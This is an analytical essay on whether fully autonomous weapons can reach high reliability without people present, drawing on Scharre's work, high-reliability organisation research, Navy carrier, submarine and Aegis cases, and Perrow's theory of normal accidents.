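# Whether fully autonomous weapons can reach high reliability without people present during operations

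## What fully autonomous weapons are and what reliability means for them

Once activated, a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no person able to supervise it or step in. Militaries are interested in such weapons partly because an enemy can jam the radio link that a remotely piloted weapon depends on. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gave the US Congress that reason and noted that US policy does not prohibit developing or using fully autonomous weapons. Speed is another reason. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News story carried by NDTV, reported that US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 states that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that, for now, a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

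A fully autonomous weapon picks its own targets, with nobody present after launch, and it can pick the wrong ones. High reliability means a very low rate of serious failure over many uses. Some organisations run other dangerous and complex technology, such as aircraft carriers, with very few serious accidents, and one explanation is that the people present notice trouble early, improvise and stop the machine. Analysts disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons could reach high reliability without people there to do this.

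### What a person can do after activation

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sorts autonomous machines by what a person can still do once they are running. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, described three types of control, which carry over to weapons as follows:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved. The person is "in the loop".
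- A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The person is "on the loop". The US Navy's Aegis ship defence system can work in this way.
- A fully autonomous weapon does the same with nobody able to watch and intervene in time. The person is "out of the loop".

Supervised weapons are common. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had them to defend bases and vehicles against attacks too sudden for people to respond to. Fully autonomous weapons are much rarer, though Ukrainian intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian munition, the V2U, was fully autonomous.

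The three types are defined by a weapon's autonomy in choosing targets, not by how sophisticated the machine is. A landmine is a simple mechanical switch, and nobody is in the loop when it goes off. Scharre and Horowitz point out that the same is true of a toaster, so they think it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without saying which task it performs alone. A missile that steers itself towards a ship is autonomous in its steering, but not in its choice of target if a sailor picked the ship.

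The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after activation "without further intervention by an operator". This definition covers supervised weapons as well as fully autonomous ones. The directive's semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which need no guidance from the crew after launch, provided that the crew follows procedures that make it likely that the missile's seeker will detect only the targets a person selected. The person may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank, so a weapon sent to find any tank of that model falls outside the category.

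The same weapon can also be fully autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on its orders. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone. According to Just Security, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), its operators reportedly still make the final decision on each attack, so in practice it is semi-autonomous. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an earlier Congressional Research Service report, makes the general point that a weapon has a definite degree of autonomy only when someone activates it with a particular target description and a particular freedom to act.

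Supervision can be real or nominal. Scharre illustrates this with a self-driving car that has a steering wheel. An attentive driver in a slow car can stop it before it hits a second pedestrian, but a distracted driver at highway speed in dense traffic has "merely the illusion of control". By the same reasoning, a supervised weapon that fires much faster than its supervisor can react is, for safety purposes, close to a fully autonomous one.

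### Before, during and after an operation

People are still involved before and after a fully autonomous weapon operates. Before launch, engineers design and test it, and a commander decides where, when and against what to use it. After the mission, investigators can work out what went wrong and programmers can change the software. Department of Defense policy requires realistic tests against an adapting enemy before a weapon enters service, monitoring while it is in service, and software that programmers can change quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

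The dispute is about the period when the weapon operates without people present. Scharre compares a fully autonomous system to a thermostat in an empty house, whose owner finds out whether it worked only after coming home. What the owner learns helps next time, but the pipes may already have frozen. Under the Pentagon's policy, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must either break off or request further input from an operator. A fully autonomous weapon can only break off, and only if its own sensors and software detect that something is wrong.

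### How often, when, and how badly

The most serious failure is an unintended engagement, an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The victims may be civilians, friendly troops, or enemy forces that nobody wanted to attack yet. In a crisis, an unintended attack on enemy forces could start a war.

A weapon's reliability depends on how often it fails. For the Department of Defense, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. A weapon that never fired would not meet this standard because, although it would have no unintended engagements, it could not carry out the mission.

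What level is acceptable depends on how many chances the weapon has to go wrong. The expected number of wrong attacks is the failure rate per encounter multiplied by the number of encounters. Suppose an air defence weapon correctly leaves friendly aircraft alone 9,999 times out of 10,000. As a test score, 99.99% looks excellent. But an air force at war flies past its own side's defences all the time, and over a million encounters with friendly aircraft the weapon would make

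1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100

wrong attacks. To bring the expected number down to one, the designers would have to cut the failure rate a hundredfold, to one in a million. The numbers are invented but the problem is not: American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nor does a short war remove it. Over only 10,000 encounters, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, if each encounter is independent of the others.

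A weapon's errors will often not be independent. Imagine two weapons that each average 100 wrong attacks per million encounters. The first errs at random, while the second errs only when a friendly aircraft approaches in one unusual way, and then it always attacks. Users who know about the second weapon's flaw can forbid that approach and prevent all its wrong attacks. Users who don't know may lose a whole squadron if its aircraft return together that way.

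The difference is predictability, meaning whether users know in advance what the weapon will do and especially when it will fail. Scharre thinks complex autonomous systems may behave as expected under most conditions, so it is a mistake to call them simply unpredictable. But nobody can check them under all conditions, so users are unsure when they will stop behaving as expected. For example, eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line. The aircraft's designers knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

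The International Committee of the Red Cross would make predictability a separate legal test. In November 2026, after a UN conference agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, the Committee urged states to prohibit those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

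Damage potential is the harm a failing weapon could do before someone can correct the failure or the weapon runs out of ammunition or endurance. According to Scharre, it depends on the hazard of the task (a 2,000-pound bomb versus a taser, a crowded area versus an empty one), the delay before someone can correct the failure, the rate of fire, the amount of ammunition and how far the weapon can travel. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous and equally reliable.

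A commander also has to add up the damage potential of every copy in use. Identical weapons run identical software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all, and an enemy who learns to trick one can trick the others. The eight F-22s failed together for this reason. Scharre argues that human error is different because thousands of soldiers across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. That is broadly right, although soldiers share training, intelligence reports and displays, so their mistakes can coincide too.

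How far a failure spreads depends on slack and coupling, two terms from the study of industrial accidents. Slack is spare time, resources or freedom of action that lets people absorb a failure before it spreads. Coupling is tight when parts are linked so closely that one failure spreads before anyone can react. A semi-autonomous weapon has slack at every pause for approval, because an operator who sees one bad shot can refuse to approve the next. A fully autonomous weapon with many missiles may have no such pause, so it could make several wrong attacks in a row. Designers could program in a delay between shots, but it would help only if a person or an independent device used it to check the previous shot.

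### The same faulty seeker on different weapons

Scharre compares four weapons that destroy enemy radars. The HARM is an American missile that homes in on a radar's signal. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it. The other two are hypothetical: a reusable radar-hunting drone that asks a remote controller to approve each target, and the same drone without the controller. Scharre supposes that all four have the same seeker, the same targeting software, and the same fault, which makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

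| Weapon | Time and area of search | Most wrong attacks per launch | Chance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | About 4.5 minutes of flight, near a known or likely radar | One | The crew can fire no more missiles |
| Harpy loitering munition | Over 2.5 hours, across a wide area | One | Operators can launch no more, but may be unable to recall those in the air |
| Drone with a controller | Long patrol over a wide area | One per approval | The controller can refuse any target or halt all attacks |
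| Fully autonomous drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours, possibly over thousands of miles | As many as its missiles allow | None until it returns or runs out of missiles |

Neither the HARM nor the Harpy needs human help after launch, but the HARM's crew has already chosen a particular radar, and the missile has neither the time nor the field of view to find much else. A fault does harm only if the wrong object is in view during the short period when the seeker is on. The Harpy flies for more than thirty times as long, so its seeker encounters many more objects. It is no more likely to misidentify any given object, but the expected number of errors, which is the failure rate multiplied by the number of encounters, is higher. The fully autonomous drone encounters even more objects and can act on its mistakes repeatedly.

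The type of weapon also changes what a person can judge at launch. A HARM crew can consider whether a particular radar stands in the middle of a town, while someone launching a Harpy can consider only whether attacking radars in that area is acceptable in general. Because a drone can return, a commander might send one to patrol a tense border before any fighting has begun, which nobody would do with a Harpy. On such a patrol, even an attack on a genuine enemy radar could be an unintended engagement of the most serious kind.

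Comparing the controlled drone with the uncontrolled one isolates the effect of the controller, because the two can share an airframe, missiles and fault. The controller receives target data, perhaps with an image of the target and its surroundings, and can refuse the attack. If a missile still goes astray, the error is limited to that missile. Scharre assumes that the controller has enough information to make a real decision, and much of the advantage disappears if approval is a formality. The controlled drone also needs a working radio link, though low bandwidth is enough, and militaries want the uncontrolled version for when that link is lost.

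I would not read the comparison as proof that fully autonomous weapons must be unreliable.

Scharre deliberately holds the fault constant to compare its consequences, which leaves open whether designers could make the fault rare enough to compensate for those consequences. The HARM also shows that strict limits on operating time and area can partly substitute for a supervisor. Scharre worries that even a failure rate below that of human-controlled weapons might not be low enough if a whole fleet failed at once.

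There are three competing views on whether a fully autonomous weapon could be highly reliable. The first is that it could not, because high reliability depends on people being present during operations to notice trouble, improvise and stop the machine. The second, which draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", is that complex, tightly coupled systems will eventually have serious accidents whether or not people are present. The third is that engineers can build in enough reliability before launch, provided that commanders use the weapon only in the places and conditions, and against the targets, that it was designed and tested for.

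## The case that high reliability needs people present during operations

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed bound to have disasters but rarely did. They saw these organisations as exceptions to Perrow's theory of normal accidents, and came to call them high-reliability organisations. Their work is the main evidence for the view that a weapon cannot be highly reliable without people present, because they traced most of the safety they saw to what people on the spot did during operations.

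Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts chose to study the US Navy's aircraft carriers, federal air traffic control, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian power company. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), they judged the carriers to be the hardest case. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart, which leaves room for error, but a carrier's crew launches and lands jets on one short, moving deck, among fuel, bombs and running engines. Many of the sailors are about 20, and almost the whole crew changes about every forty months.

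### What kept the flight decks safe

A jet landing on an aircraft carrier catches a cable stretched across the deck, and engines below brake the cable. Sailors have to set four of these engines by hand for each aircraft. An engine set for too heavy an aircraft can tear the hook out of the jet, and one set for too light an aircraft can let the jet roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams in separate compartments make the settings, two other stations repeat them, and up to a dozen people listen in. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced listeners were waiting for anything that did not fit the routine and reacted to it almost at once, though they hardly followed the words.

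By April 1987 the carrier USS Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft. Veterans thought there had been six or seven serious errors across the fleet in twenty years, and from this the researchers estimated a rate of about one per million settings. A deployment involves 30,000 to 40,000 settings, so this rate means one serious error every 25 to 33 deployments. The estimate relies on people's memories, but it matches the rate that the invented air defence weapon in the earlier example would have needed to make only one wrong attack.

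Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck also had a duty to suspend operations on seeing a danger, without asking permission. Officers did not punish a sailor they later judged to be wrong, and they often publicly praised one who was right. This rule is unusual for a military organisation, and it exists because events on the deck move too fast for sailors to wait for an answer from the chain of command.

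Much of what the crew knew was not in any manual. Crews had learned to handle jets and angled decks at sea by trial and error, and they passed the knowledge on by training one another. The researchers doubted that any one person in the Navy knew all the tasks involved. The Navy tried to install a computer system on the carrier USS Carl Vinson that would have worked as intended only if someone had entered nearly everything about how the ship ran. The researchers thought this was close to impossible without a large special effort to gather the information. Replacing a crew by programming in what it knows presents the same difficulty. A machine that learned from recordings of the crew at work would avoid some of this difficulty, but it would learn only from the events that were recorded.

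One carrier in the study had its training before deployment cut by two weeks to save money, and had to finish it during a demanding exercise. The risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This is the closest the research comes to an experiment. It is good evidence that practice matters, but it cannot show that people need to be present, because the crew was aboard either way.

The whole research programme has the same gap. Every organisation in it had people present, so the researchers never compared an operation with people to a similar one without them. Roberts concedes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a later look back at the project, that most such research starts by picking organisations that already seem reliable. The group also studied only parts of larger organisations. Roberts names the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant as the site studied at Pacific Gas and Electric,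 whose gas pipeline later exploded in San Bruno, California.

Rochlin's criteria for a high-reliability organisation, which Roberts reprints, include actively managing the technology in real time. If that is part of the definition, then a high-reliability organisation by definition needs somebody, or something, managing operations as they happen. The question for weapons is whether they can achieve a very low rate of serious failure without such management.

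### Which habits need someone there

In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarized the findings as five habits, which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich later applied to AI. His paper *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) describes the habits in enough detail to assess whether each could be maintained without a person present during operation.

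- Preoccupation with failure. Staff report every mistake and near miss, and treat a long quiet spell as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. Most of this happens after an operation, so nobody has to be there, but somebody does need a record. Suppose a loitering munition starts to dive on a friendly radar, breaks off, and an hour later destroys itself on a proper target. Unless it sent its data home first, its users will count the flight as a success.
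- Reluctance to simplify. People with different training offer rival explanations of the same event and pick holes in each other's. Engineers can do a lot of this before launch. Once the weapon is flying, though, it has only the categories and checks that they gave it.
- Sensitivity to operations. A small group keeps a detailed picture of what is going on, and keeps asking whether the known inputs explain what the system is doing. This habit exists only during operation. Either people do it or a monitoring program has to.
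- Commitment to resilience. Teams rehearse surprises so that they can improvise when a real one comes. The rehearsal comes earlier, but the improvising has to happen while things are going wrong.
- Authority passing to whoever has the expertise. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt the work, and in an emergency the decision goes to the person who knows most, whatever their rank. This takes several people with different knowledge, so even a single remote supervisor would supply only part of it.

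A fully autonomous weapon therefore loses the last three habits during operation unless a machine can take them over. Dietterich thinks machines should take over some of the work. An AI system could monitor its own behaviour and surroundings for anomalies. It could combine several models, so that an error in one does not decide the result, and make new plans as events unfold instead of following a fixed policy. It could also keep track of what it is good at and pass other problems to the right person. Dietterich would also let it monitor the human team for overconfidence and inattention, and halt operations when it found them.

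These proposals narrow the gap between a crew and a machine, but Dietterich designed them for people and AI working together, and a weapon that has lost contact with people cannot refer a problem to them.

Dietterich also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot be highly reliable, and gives an example from policing. In 15 deployments of face recognition at public events, police in South Wales found 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of the alarms were wrong. That error rate could be tolerable if officers check each alarm before acting. But an American police officer whose body camera has face recognition has no time to check when confronting someone thought to be armed. Even if the system were equally accurate in both places, only the first organisation could use it safely. A fully autonomous weapon is closer to the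 second case, since no one checks its targets before it attacks.

### Submarines and the work done before sailing

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has one of the best records in the field, but it supports this view less clearly than the flight decks do. It began after the submarine USS Thresher sank on a test dive in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best account of the sinking. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. Shipyard workers had tested 145 of them with ultrasound and found 14% substandard, which suggests more than 400 bad joints in all. At least one probably gave way and flooded the engine room. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast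 tanks.

A trained crew was on the spot but could not reach the equipment it needed to stop the flooding. People can rescue a failing machine only if its designers gave them a way to do it.

SUBSAFE certifies a submarine's design, materials, fabrication and testing. Workers sign for each job, independent reviewers check the records, and the Navy will not certify even good work without those records. From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. The U.S. Naval Institute puts the deaths at 454. The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard, was not certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to causes the programme would not have prevented.

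At the old rate, the Navy would have expected about 13 losses in the forty years before Sullivan's testimony. That there were none is striking, even though the comparison is rough. Submarines changed a great deal over the period, and Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*, warns that the historical total depends on whether one counts, for example, boats that sank in shipyards or that the Navy later raised.

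Most of the work behind a submarine's reliability takes place before it sails. This seems to support the case for building reliability in beforehand more than the claim that reliability comes from people present during operations.

Defenders of the view have a partial answer. SUBSAFE aims both to keep water out and to maintain the systems that let a crew control flooding and recover from it (Eccles, 2013, *Submarine Safety in the U. S. Navy*). The crew operates those systems and carries out some of the regular inspections. The programme is also narrow, excluding weapons, fire and the reactor, which have their own safety programmes. Engineers know what pressure a pipe joint has to withstand and can test it to that pressure, but they have no comparable list of everything a weapon's sensors might meet in a war.

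The Navy has also used the method for more than pipes. When it introduced electronic steering controls on its Seawolf-class submarines, it set up a similar programme for them without waiting for an accident. I think SUBSAFE shows that a strict enough organisation can prevent almost all well-understood failures in advance. How far that applies to a weapon depends on how well its designers understand the ways it can fail.

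### How an Aegis crew uses automation

The Aegis ship defence system is a closer comparison than a submarine. For his book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis training centre in Virginia and watched its commander, Captain Pete Galluch, run a team through simulated attacks.

The system's computer follows rules that the Navy calls doctrine. Months before a deployment, officers and senior sailors write the rules for the threats they expect to meet, and the captain approves them. The rules for the Persian Gulf can differ from those for the western Pacific. Each rule can use one of four settings:

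- Manual: sailors carry out the engagement themselves.
- Semi-Auto: the computer works out part of the firing solution, and a person decides whether to fire.
- Auto SM: the computer does more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile leaves.
- Auto-Special: the computer fires at whatever meets the rule unless a person stops it.

Aegis is a supervised autonomous weapon only in the Auto-Special setting. A captain can mix settings, for instance by requiring a person's approval to fire at aircraft while letting the computer fire at cruise missiles, which leave less time to react. Galluch had spent months at sea with no doctrine active. A trained team can fire manually in under a minute, so Auto-Special is useful mainly when more missiles are coming in than ten or twelve people can handle.

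The crew can also disable the weapons physically. The fire inhibit switch needs a key, and no voltage can reach the missiles until someone turns it to green, regardless of the computer's output. When a ship arrives in a new area, the crew runs its doctrine with the missiles disabled to see whether local traffic would trigger it. In the Auto-Special demonstration, the officer in charge of the key turned it to green only after the target appeared, and back to red as soon as the missile launched. In a final run, Galluch had the team abort a missile after launch, and it destroyed itself in flight.

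Some of this can be done without a crew present. Engineers could write rules for each mission of a fully autonomous weapon, and could fly it over the area with its warhead disabled to see what it would have attacked. But they could not reproduce the crew's control over when the weapon fires. The crew lets the automation fire for a few seconds at a time, at a target that people are already looking at, so a fault in the rules has very little time to do harm.

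When Scharre wrote, Aegis crews had gone nearly thirty years without an accident like the one in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American fighters returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman for enemy missiles and fired at them. It destroyed one, and both crew members ejected. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", and the officer responsible gave no order to cease fire or break off for almost five minutes after the first report.

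Accounts differ on whether the people on the ship kept the second missile from hitting the fighter. AP reported that the ship stopped it shortly before impact. The fighter's crew told investigators that they saw the missile's motor burn out and that it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Both accounts could be true if the abort came late, but the episode is not clear evidence that the human fail-safe worked.

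U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the USS Gettysburg's accidental shootdown of a Navy F/A-18 to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors did not challenge a bad decision firmly enough. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the rest of its group. The system that identifies friendly aircraft was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know it.

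Proponents of high-reliability theory can say that the Gettysburg's crew had stopped being a high-reliability organisation. That is plausible, but it is a risky defence, because if every accident with people present shows only that they were the wrong people or badly trained, no accident could ever count against the theory. The Gettysburg accident does not refute the more modest claim that people are necessary for high reliability but not sufficient for it.

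The evidence on flight decks needs a similar update. In May 2025 the Truman lost a jet when its arresting gear failed during a landing. Maintenance crews had not noticed that a part was missing, and a pin had worked loose over at least 50 landings while the ship was busy fighting. UA.News' *US Navy records most Class A incidents in a decade* summarises Navy figures for the fiscal year 2026, which show 16 aviation mishaps of the most serious class and 11 involving ships. These totals cover the whole Navy in a year that included a war with Iran, so they don't give an accident rate for carriers. Rochlin and colleagues, who had watched carriers in peacetime, wrote that the balance between safety and effectiveness would shift in war.

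### Scharre's argument

*Army of None* combines this evidence into the best-known argument against expecting high reliability from fully autonomous weapons. Set out in steps, with a note on what supports each, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A few organisations operate complex, dangerous technology with very few serious accidents. (Observed, though mostly in peacetime.)
2. They manage it because people learn from daily operations and near misses, notice trouble, adapt and intervene. (Researchers observed the practices. They inferred that the practices explain the record.)
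3. War offers much less of this experience, because militaries spend most of their time at peace and training cannot reproduce combat. (Partly observed, partly inferred.)
4. In war an enemy looks for flaws in a weapon and exploits them, and the weapon cannot adapt until a person changes it or the way they use it. (The enemy's behaviour is observed. The limit on the machine is inferred from the automation of the time.)
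5. A fully autonomous weapon has no people present during its operation. (True by definition.)
6. So the machine itself would have to be highly reliable. It would need to tolerate faults, default to a safe state, and be predictable to its users but not to the enemy. (Inferred from the steps above.)
7. No such machine has existed. (Scharre's reading of the record in 2018.)

Conclusion: there is good reason to doubt that fully autonomous weapons can reach high reliability in war.

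Scharre doubts that fully autonomous weapons can reach high reliability without people present, but does not claim that it is impossible, and the premises would not support a stronger conclusion. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, that people are what makes these organisations reliable. This is a reasonable inference, since sailors on the flight deck do catch errors, and anyone who has watched them do so will find it hard to believe that the deck would be as safe without them. But evidence that people caused the low accident rate does not show that nothing else could. SUBSAFE, for example, gets a similar result with most of the work done on shore.

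John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's review of the Patriot shootdowns, told Scharre that Aegis crews get constant feedback because they use their system every day at sea. Patriot crews mostly watch their screens in peacetime, which supports the premise about experience in war. A fully autonomous weapon that sits in a container until a war starts would give its users even less to learn from. Software can run through millions of simulated encounters, which no crew can, but whether that makes up for the lack of real use depends on how closely the simulation resembles the war.

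The claim that machines cannot adapt has weakened more than the rest of this case. In the 2016 report, Scharre called autonomous systems brittle, meaning that they do exactly what their programmers told them, even when the situation has changed and a person would see that the instructions no longer make sense. He added in a footnote that a future machine with general intelligence might cope with novelty but bring other, possibly worse dangers. AI systems have since become far better at handling situations that nobody scripted, but a weapon would still have to adapt correctly with the computing power it can carry, while an enemy tries to mislead it.

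Scharre thinks the decision to remove people should depend on how much damage the weapon could do, not on whether it makes fewer mistakes than they do. If a machine does some part of an attack better than a person, he thinks the military should automate that part and keep the person as a fail-safe, much as airlines use autopilots and still put pilots in the cockpit.

Scharre gives the example of a machine gun with a worn or missing catch, which keeps firing after the gunner lets go of the trigger. This happened at his outpost in Afghanistan, where the gun put a line of holes across a wall until someone broke the ammunition belt. Nobody died. In 2007 a similar malfunction in a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers, although an officer risked her life trying to stop it. So a person nearby helps only if there is time and a safe way to reach the machine. A runaway autonomous weapon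 would be worse than either gun because it would aim its fire.

The reply is strongest when a person can supervise the weapon. It is weaker when the enemy has jammed the radio link, because the only alternatives to an unsupervised weapon are then to use no weapon or to send a crew into danger. Commanders might decide that the risk of using a less reliable weapon is worth taking, but that decision would not make the weapon more reliable.

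### An Aegis with nobody aboard

Scharre compares using an offensive fully autonomous weapon to turning Auto-Special on aboard an Aegis ship, turning the key to green, pointing the ship towards an area where communications do not work, and then having everyone get off. He compares using a fleet of these weapons to doing this with many ships at once.

Imagining the ship without a crew is a very good way to see what the crew contributes. The radar, missiles and rules are the same, and the computer was already deciding when to fire in Auto-Special. The ship has lost only the people who might turn the key back, abort a missile, or notice that the identification system has failed. Most naval officers would presumably still be horrified by such a ship, which suggests they think those people matter.

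The example of a crewless Aegis is less fair as an argument about all fully autonomous weapons. Engineers designed Aegis for use with a crew, so it is bound to look dangerous without one. A weapon designed to work without a crew might carry two missiles instead of a ship's full load, search a small patch of open sea for an hour, and shut itself down if its sensors gave conflicting readings. That weapon might still be unreliable, but the Aegis example does not show that it would be.

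When Scharre raised the idea of a fully autonomous ship with Galluch, it was the only question in a four-hour interview that the captain couldn't answer immediately. "I don't have a lot of good answers for that," Galluch said, then began to work out how people might learn to trust such a ship. The Navy would have to "build a little, test a little", using detailed computer models, real-world trials and live firing. Even then, Galluch expected something like the Vincennes shootdown early on. The Navy had taken thirty years to understand Aegis, and it would have to start over with a fully autonomous weapon.

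Scharre reports this as support for the sceptical view, and Galluch's alarm does support it, but Galluch did not call the task impossible. The captain described a long programme of testing with at least one disaster along the way, which is roughly how the Navy came to run Aegis and submarines as safely as it does. After the Vincennes accident, though, the Navy could retrain the crews who would be at the consoles next time, whereas after an accident with a crewless ship it could change only the machine and the orders it sailed with.

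## The case that serious accidents cannot be ruled out, with or without people

Charles Perrow was more pessimistic than the Berkeley researchers. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident no matter how careful their designers and crews are. His argument also applies to systems with people aboard. Someone who accepts it may still want a person near an autonomous weapon, but mainly to limit the damage from an accident.

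Perrow looked for two properties, complex interaction and tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, often because unrelated parts share a power supply, a pipe or a room. Tight coupling means that there is "no slack or buffer or give" between two parts. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, applies Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons and predicts that at least some of them will have both properties.

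The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any large system contains small faults, such as a worn seal or a mislabelled switch. Most do no harm alone, and designers provide backups for the ones they foresee.
2. Nobody can check every combination of faults. A machine with 1,000 parts has about half a million pairs of parts and 166 million groups of three.
3. Given enough use, an unchecked combination will occur. The operators will see its effects without knowing the cause.
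4. If the parts are tightly coupled, the failure will spread before the operators work out what is wrong.

Perrow also thought that organisations could not solve this problem through better management. Jeffrey Ding summarises the reasoning in *Machine Failing* (2024). Tight coupling requires central control, because small mishaps escalate quickly, but complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the system. A fully autonomous weapon can apply centrally written rules on the spot and at once, but only by giving up that local understanding. If the rules do not fit what is happening, nobody is there to work out why.

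### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. It began when moisture from a leaking seal reached an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that helped cool the reactor. Backup pumps started automatically, but someone had left valves closed on both backup lines, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this.

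The reactor then shut itself down, as designed. Its fuel kept producing heat, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release steam. The valve should have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped as steam. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed. But the light on the panel showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off.

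The operators also had no instrument that measured the water level in the reactor core. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank. That level was high, so they assumed the core was covered and turned off a pump that had started automatically. Figures in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* indicate that the cooling system was then losing about 750 gallons a minute more than it gained.

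The first failures at Three Mile Island happened within 13 seconds. According to Scharre, who follows Perrow's account, the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valves and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the core was badly damaged and the cleanup cost about $1 billion. A week after the accident, the NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) listed six human, design and mechanical failures that had combined to cause it.

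Almost any of those failures was preventable. If the operators had left the pumps running, the stuck valve would have been a minor nuisance. Perrow answered that this is obvious only afterwards, because nobody knew in advance which six failures would coincide. Scharre likewise thinks it wrong to blame operators who acted on the best information they had. The accident also shows that slack has limits. The operators had more than two hours, a long time in weapons operations, and spent most of it treating the wrong problem.

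### Near misses with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory and the rival high-reliability theory against the history of the US military's nuclear weapons. He found that the organisations in charge of the weapons had serious near misses, even though they were disciplined and had strong reasons to be careful.

In 1979, missile-warning computers falsely reported a major Soviet attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Ding attributes the false alarm to coincidences that nobody could reasonably have predicted, including data from a training tape being entered just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed.

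Sagan's comparison of the two theories, which UNIDIR reproduces, gives several reasons why discipline may not be enough. Backups can cause accidents because they make a system more complicated and encourage people to take risks. Organisations cannot train for dangers they have not imagined. After an accident, people write poor reports to protect themselves, so others learn less from it. Safety also competes with other aims. Nuclear weapons, for example, have to be safe but also ready to launch at very short notice. UNIDIR expects the same conflict with autonomous weapons, since a commander who wants surprise may prefer radio silence to being able to watch a weapon and shut it down.

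None of the near misses led to a nuclear strike. Optimists can take this as evidence that the safeguards worked, while UNIDIR credits the intuition and initiative of individuals. UNIDIR's explanation supports Perrow's view that false alarms will happen, but it also supports having someone present to question them. A fully autonomous weapon could suffer the same kind of false alarm with nobody there to question it.

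### One fault in a whole fleet

Scharre compares a person who approves each attack to a circuit breaker, because the pause for approval loosens the coupling between one attack and the next. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, the US Army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. Despite this precaution, another battery shot down an American F/A-18 a little over a week later. Scharre argues that human control limited the losses to individual aircraft, whereas a Patriot with nobody to stop it might have kept firing.

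A fleet adds the risk of common-mode failure, in which one cause disables or misleads several supposedly independent parts at once. At Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, the backup generators were meant to take over if others failed, but a tsunami came over the flood wall and knocked out 12 of the 13. Weapons hundreds of miles apart can also fail together if they run identical software.

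Suppose that an air force sends out 200 fully autonomous drones with four missiles each, and that all of them share a fault that makes them mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones. At worst they make

200 × 4 = 800

wrong attacks. This assumes that every drone meets the conditions that trigger the fault, finds at least four friendly vehicles, and fires one missile at each. If only one drone in ten meets those conditions, the maximum falls to 80.

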